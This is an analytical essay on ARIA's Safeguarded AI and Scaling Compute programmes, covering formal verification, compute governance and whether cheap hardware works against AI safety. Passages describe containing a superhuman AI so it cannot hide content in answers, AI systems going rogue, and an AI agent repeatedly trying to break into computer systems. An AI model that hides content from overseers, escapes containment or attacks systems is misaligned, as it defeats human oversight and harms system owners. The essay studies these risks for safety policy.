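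For example, a fleet of agents could verify the software that receives messages at a power station. If one agent proves that the program never reads past the end of a message, the others can rely on this result without proving it again. If another agent rewrites part of the program to make it faster, the database can reject the change unless it comes with a valid proof. The database then rechecks only what the change affects. Each agent works on its own copy, so hundreds can try different approaches without waiting for each other. When two copies conflict, the database identifies the requirement they break.

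Some systems, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network, are too complicated for an ordinary proof. The thesis proposes certificates for these. Suppose a controller halves *x*, the error in the grid's frequency, every second. Let *V* = *x*². One second later, *V* is (*x*/2)² = *x*²/4, so it always shrinks unless the error is already zero. This calculation covers every starting error and every later second, so none of them need to be simulated.

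*V* is a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose steady fall shows that a system is settling down. Nobody could write one by hand for a large neural controller, so an AI would train a second network to serve as *V*, and a checker would confirm that the network's output falls wherever it should. Checking this is still hard, but usually much easier than finding the function.

All of this has to work for very different systems, so the theory teams are trying to create a common language that can describe software, electronics, physical processes and random events, and that lets people combine the descriptions. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

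People would still have to read the specification and the assumptions, though not the proofs. The toolkit is supposed to help them by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. Even a large number of correct proofs achieves very little if the specified requirement is wrong, and Ammann concedes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting specifications right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

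### Eight attempts to prove software secure

In its cybersecurity call, which opened on 20 May 2026, ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people currently write software. An attack over a network works by pushing a program into a state that its designers did not intend, so a proof that rules out every such state would prevent these attacks.

Between 2012 and 2017, a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, produced verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break. The obstacle was the labour that verification required. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI could reduce that labour. In a 2025 benchmark, off-the-shelf models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, but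 only 27 per cent in another.

The argument leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with suppliers or measure a chip's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that the attacks the argument covers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

The projects run in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, then independent attackers spend a week trying to break it. In the last week the team studies the results and picks its next target. The attackers can follow the team's work throughout, which makes the test demanding. Including attackers is sensible because a proof doesn't show whether the team forgot a line of attack.

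ARIA had planned to fund three to six teams from a £20 million budget that also covered the attackers, but it has since announced eight projects worth £22 million. The projects, which are too new to have results, range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The announcement is undated, but it appears above items from 29 October 2026 in ARIA's *Insights*, so it probably came at the end of October or in November.

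Anthropic's 123 libraries are encouraging for these teams, but they also make ARIA's funding a little harder to justify. ARIA says it funds things that are unlikely to happen without it, and it cancelled the machine-learning part because AI companies were going to develop the skills anyway. One of those companies is now verifying software at scale. The best argument for the funding is probably that AI companies have less reason to do the slow work around the proofs, such as agreeing specifications with the operators of water systems and persuading them to replace software that already works. The call does judge teams on their plans for adoption, but this argument will look weak if the projects produce only impressive proofs.

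### The money changes places

At launch, Safeguarded AI was the larger programme, with £59 million to Scaling Compute's £42 million. By 2026 Scaling Compute had nearly £100 million, while Safeguarded AI still had £59 million. If the government's extra money for the Lab is in addition to the nearly £100 million, Scaling Compute has about twice as much as Safeguarded AI.

Racks of AI chips cost more than mathematicians, so the difference in funding doesn't mean that ARIA cares half as much about safety. ARIA expects a typical cybersecurity team to have two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. The £18 million also stayed within Safeguarded AI. Some of it may have funded contract increases worth £10.6 million that Hash, Galois and Ink & Switch, three companies that work on tools of this kind, received between April and June 2026.

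The published figures for Safeguarded AI are slightly inconsistent. The theory and software calls, the first applications phase, the £18 million and the cybersecurity projects come to about £63 million, more than the £59 million figure even without the work on ethics and governance. ARIA may have paid out less than it offered in some calls, or the £59 million figure may be out of date.

### Where the programmes now touch

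The new safety thesis finally gives the two programmes a common subject. Its possible applications include verifying processors and checking a chip's detailed logic design against the specification of what the chip should do. This matters because, according to the cybersecurity call, an attacker who can't break a program may still attack the compiled code or the chip underneath it. ARIA also wants teams to secure the systems that run AI models, so that nobody can steal a model or read another customer's data.

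The Scaling Inference Lab builds such systems and plans to use open interfaces that outsiders could inspect. One of its partners, Sequrity.AI, already works on secure inference, and Ammann has worked on hardware guarantees. ARIA has not announced any project for a Safeguarded AI team to verify part of a Lab rack, though it would be a natural one.

The analogue chips would be harder to verify, because noise and small flaws in their components affect their answers. At best, a proof could establish upper limits on how often the answers are wrong and by how much. The theory teams want to model systems like these, which mix continuous physics with chance, so the chips could be a good test of their work.

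The two programmes have funded some of the same institutions. The University of Edinburgh has a £2.06 million Scaling Compute contract and also led one of the theory projects that Safeguarded AI has closed. Cornell University has a hardware team and is a partner in another closed theory project. These are large universities and the projects are separate, so the overlap probably means little. The registers for July to September 2025 and January to June 2026 list no company with new contracts under both programmes.

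## What ARIA's leaders say, and whether cheaper hardware works against safety

ARIA's leaders have discussed both programmes fairly often, but almost always separately. None of them seems to have said publicly whether cheaper AI hardware helps or harms the effort to make AI safe, and no one outside ARIA seems to have publicly criticised or defended the pairing. The leaders' separate remarks still show what each of them hopes for, and one of davidad's is highly relevant to whether the programmes conflict.

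### One programme at a time

Bramhavar's public case for Scaling Compute has mostly been about cost, speed and energy. On IEEE Spectrum's podcast *Fixing the Future*, he discussed new ways to make AI faster and more energy efficient. In February 2025 he wrote that there was a basic mismatch between the supply of compute and the demand for it, and that technologies to increase supply would have "major economic, geopolitical, and societal implications", a phrase that allows for bad effects as well as good ones.

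Seven months later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Clifford and Gur whether Britain could make safe AI its speciality. Clifford pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 80 machine-learning researchers. He also denied that regulation and innovation are simply opposed, giving the example of Britain's open banking rules, which had created a market for new banks. Gur brought up Safeguarded AI, and said nobody would adopt its methods if they looked like something that "squashes the value that could come out of AI". His example was a project by the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca to let AI control drug manufacturing, which companies can't yet automate because they don't know enough about how the controls would affect the drugs. Gur thus presented safety largely as a way to use AI in more places. Scaling Compute came up only when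 Gur described closing two of its projects.

Speaking generally about ARIA, Gur said it exists to create new technical options, while policymakers decide what happens with them. He admitted that he had at first kept the agency "a little bit too distant" from policy and regulation. Leaving that decision to policymakers is fair as long as politicians can still refuse an option. It works less well for a cheap chip, because they could hardly withdraw it once several countries were making it.

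Clifford said that ARIA tests every programme by asking whether it would justify the agency's existence "if it succeeded, and it was the only thing that succeeded". For Scaling Compute, this means imagining that AI hardware becomes very cheap and Safeguarded AI fails. A critic would worry about exactly this case, and it would be useful to know how ARIA's board answered it.

Gur left early in 2026. In a farewell note, *Stay bold, ARIA*, he wrote that "hunger for impact rather than fear of failure" had driven the agency's decisions. His successor, Kathleen Fisher, has worked on provable safety, as davidad has. ARIA's announcement of her appointment led with the verified flight-control software from her DARPA programme.

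In ARIA's *100 days in* (2026), an interview published on 29 May, Fisher picked out Safeguarded AI as close to her own background. She said AI is flexible but can do something "very stupid or untrustworthy", while formal methods are trustworthy but very hard to use. The programme is trying to combine the flexibility of AI with the trustworthiness of formal methods. Scaling Compute didn't come up in the interview.

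Fisher has also asked every Programme Director for an "impact maximisation plan", a strategy for getting research out of the laboratory and into use. This request has different implications for the two programmes, because wide use is close to the whole aim of a safety tool, whereas a critic would fear wide use of cheap AI hardware.

### The one sentence that names both

ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), which went to Parliament in July, comes closest to giving a joint account. In it, Clifford wrote that ARIA had made "bold revisions" to its AI programmes to keep up with the technology, "while staying true to their original intent". That is roughly right for Scaling Compute, which still aims to make AI cheaper, though it now concentrates on running models instead of training them. It is less accurate for Safeguarded AI, which has given up on making the gatekeeper the normal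 way to deploy powerful AI.

Fisher organised her statement around three "miracles" that ARIA could achieve. The first was breakthrough science, such as work that could "redefine what we mean by safe AI". The second was impact on society, for which she cited the £50 million for the Scaling Inference Lab. The third was a change in what people believe is possible. She did not suggest that the Lab would make AI safer, or that safe AI needed the Lab.

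Both programmes appear together in only one sentence, where ARIA lists three changes it made after early lessons: it altered parts of Safeguarded AI, doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, and started a second programme on brain technology. All the changes have in common is that ARIA revised its plans, so the list is not evidence of a policy on AI.

The same report does show ARIA paying more attention to its programmes as a group. ARIA now reviews each programme every year and counts passive management of the portfolio among its top three strategic risks. Pippy James, the deputy chief executive, oversees portfolio strategy, a job that now includes noticing if two programmes work against each other, although ARIA does not include that possibility among the risks it describes.

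In August Fisher reorganised the opportunity spaces, and The Sociable quoted her as saying ARIA had combined 14 into seven. She explained in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that directors kept arriving at the same technologies, and that seemingly separate opportunities were "connected frontiers". But Scaling Compute shares its space with a programme on smell, while Safeguarded AI is still in a different space.

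A month later, board member Sarah Hunter interviewed Bramhavar about his programme. Hunter chairs the board's ethics committee, so this was a good opportunity to ask about misuse. In its written account, ARIA covers chips, networks and racks but does not mention AI safety.

### Davidad and Ammann in 2026

On 30 April, ARIA (2026) marked davidad's handover to Ammann. Since the handover, davidad has explained in more detail than anyone else at ARIA why the original plan no longer works.

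In a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad said he still thinks it is technically possible to keep a superhuman AI in a secure container and ask it only for things that have a single correct answer. A request for a face mask design, for example, would include perhaps 50 ranked tie-breakers, such as the smoothest possible shape, so that only one design could satisfy them all. The AI would have to prove that its design was the best, which would leave it no freedom to hide anything in the answer. Davidad guesses that tasks of this kind produce 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

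He also has a better answer to the critics who said nobody could model biology well enough to verify it. Engineers could prove that an automated factory makes nothing except protective masks, which is much easier than proving that a piece of DNA is harmless. Someone would still have to get the masks to people in time.

He said the politics had failed. From 2022 to 2025 he had worked on the assumption that international agreement would make "all of the players who have enough compute to be dangerous" use his method or an equivalent one. He gave up that assumption after Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that China had a huge project to break its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He didn't know whether the project would succeed, but he thought it "completely ruins game theory". An agreement to slow down lasts only if neither side expects to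 gain by racing. If China's leaders believe they will soon have their own advanced chips, they have much less reason to accept a limit.

The safety plan Davidad described needed dangerous amounts of compute to stay under the control of a few actors, and he abandoned it partly because that might not happen. Meanwhile, ARIA's Scaling Compute programme was trying to make compute 1,000 times cheaper. Davidad did not mention the programme in these remarks and has not publicly made this connection, which is an inference from his argument.

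He now expects some AI systems to go rogue, and hopes that a larger number of well-behaved ones will form a coalition against them, using the programme's tools to prove things to each other. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 5 per cent, down from above 70 per cent in 2022, partly because long conversations with recent models have given him the impression that they have become wiser. He admits that this evidence is "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence", so other people have little reason to rely on it. His 5 per cent also leaves out the gradual loss of human control to AI, which he considers inevitable and not necessarily bad.

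Ammann's public position is more conventional. In her profile for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, she describes her subject as AI assurance and the resilience of civilisation, with work running "from secure silicon to software". In August 2025 she published a report with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, on building verification into AI hardware, so that a chip could provide evidence of how people are using it without revealing their private data. This is meant to build trust and limit misuse. She wrote the report in a personal capacity, so it is not ARIA's policy. Davidad had earlier discussed how to build safety into chips in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI* (2025).

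Both directors of the safety programme have therefore thought seriously about hardware, mostly as a place to enforce rules. They have not publicly discussed what happens to those rules when the hardware gets very cheap.

### What a thousandfold cut would change

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of getting more AI performance for the same money. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that those who spend the most can reach a higher level than before.

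If Scaling Compute met its original target, a training run that now costs £100 million would cost £100,000. The access effect is that a university department or a small criminal group could then afford one. The performance effect is that a company that kept spending £100 million would get 1,000 times as much compute.

The two effects happen together, so small developers don't catch up. A developer with £100 million can still buy 1,000 times as much compute as one with £100,000. Cheaper hardware may therefore have little effect on the risk that one group will outmatch everyone else. But if a certain amount of compute is enough to train a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the risk depends on how many people can afford that amount, even if the largest companies have better models.

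Pilz and colleagues think the biggest spenders will usually discover dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare before those abilities spread. They advise leading developers to test their models carefully and share what they find, and governments to build defences during the delay. A sudden fall in cost would shorten the delay.

Cheaper hardware could also work against safety through inference, which Scaling Compute now concentrates on. Cheap inference lets people who already have a model run it far more, though it doesn't help anyone train one. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into a computer system each time it tries, and each try is independent. Ten tries give it about a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If each try cost a thousandth as much, the same money would buy 10,000 tries and raise the chance to about 63 per cent, without any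 improvement in the model.

### Rules that need compute to be scarce

Governments use compute to regulate AI because it is easier to measure than danger. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that AI chips do. A chip doing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need about 7 million hours to reach that threshold, which would cost about £10 million at a rental price of £1.50 an hour. Few organisations can pay that, so regulators have few to watch, but at a thousandth of the cost the bill would be about £10,000.

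The European Commission can change the threshold as hardware improves. It could have thousands of developers to supervise if it keeps the present figure, but raising the figure 1,000-fold would again limit supervision to the largest companies. Models as powerful as those the Commission now worries about would then escape the presumption.

The analogue chips would create a stranger problem, because the Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, a digital format that a grid of resistors doesn't use. Someone would have to work out an equivalent, though lawyers could presumably agree on one.

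Export controls also depend on scarcity. The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and this works only because so few companies can produce either. Circuits that compute with resistors or noise might not need the smallest transistors. If they worked well, a country could make competitive AI chips with older equipment it already owned.

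That is still speculative, but the Scaling Inference Lab's work with cheap and older graphics chips is real, and a company under export controls would like to do the same. I would not give this too much weight, because Chinese companies have strong engineers and good reason to work on it themselves.

Davidad's remaining hope for cooperation is that the United States and China could agree to keep their most capable models for vetted organisations, which he thinks is possible because each could still race the other. This has a similar weakness, since vetting users achieves little if the people it keeps out can afford to train such a model themselves.

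Cheap compute undermines Ammann's plan for Safeguarded AI much less than the 2024 plan. The 2024 plan needed the leading developers to accept a slower and safer route, so anything that added developers made it harder. Ammann's plan assumes that powerful AI will spread and tries to make society better able to withstand it. Cheap compute makes that work more urgent, since Ammann's teams would have less time to secure important systems before more people could attack them.

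### The case that they don't conflict

One possible reply, which ARIA has made itself, is that cheaper hardware would give more people access to AI. Wider access could be good for safety, because most people outside the large companies can't train a frontier model to study how it goes wrong, and with cheap enough hardware they could.

This is a good argument for access, but it also implies what the critics predict, that cheap hardware would reach careless or malicious people as well as careful academics. ARIA would need some reason to think the academics would make better use of it, and it hasn't offered one.

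ARIA does not appear to have made the remaining replies itself. The simplest is that its programme is too small to matter. Scaling Compute's budget of nearly £100 million is about what ARIA said it cost to train one of the largest models, while the biggest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. These companies will keep making compute cheaper whatever ARIA does.

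But ARIA aims to fund work that is unlikely to happen otherwise. If Scaling Compute meets that standard, it could lead to cheap hardware that the industry would have missed, so its small budget doesn't make it harmless. If the industry would have developed the hardware anyway, the programme does no harm, but ARIA had less reason to fund it. The argument that the industry would have done the work anyway is probably stronger for the Lab, which tests systems that companies are already developing, than for the more unusual chips.

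The target is also a long way off. Epoch AI (2024) estimated in *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* that performance per dollar improves by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, cost halves about every 2.6 years, so a thousandfold fall, which is about ten halvings, would take about 26 years. A four-year programme aiming for the same fall will most likely fall well short. Even a successful inventor might keep much of the saving as profit by charging only a little less than competitors.

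The twenty-six-year figure overstates how much the programme could change, though, because better software also makes AI cheaper. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction would take less than seven years. If this trend and the hardware trend both continued, the cost of a given capability would fall 1,000-fold in a little over five years, even without ARIA's programme.

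These figures are rough and come from data that is now a few years old, and the software estimate in particular is very uncertain. They suggest that if Scaling Compute succeeded completely, future AI systems would arrive about five years sooner. In 2022, davidad estimated that his safety plan needed five to ten years of research, so five years would have been at least half of the time it needed.

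The reply most specific to these two programmes is that proofs need compute too. If computing became 1,000 times cheaper, the £200,000 that a cybersecurity team can spend on compute each cycle would buy what costs £200 million today. A team could then try to verify systems that nobody would consider verifying now.

Attackers could buy the cheaper hardware too. Defenders have an advantage where they can use proofs, because a correct proof rules out a whole class of attacks, however many times an attacker tries. In the earlier example, the agent with 10,000 tries would get nowhere if a proof had reduced its chance per try from 1 in 10,000 to zero. But attackers can start at once on existing software, nearly all of it unverified, while defenders have to write specifications and persuade owners to replace things that seem to work. Cheaper chips speed up the search for proofs but do very little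 for that slower work. Cheap inference would therefore help attackers most if it came before verified software was common, and defenders most if it came afterwards.
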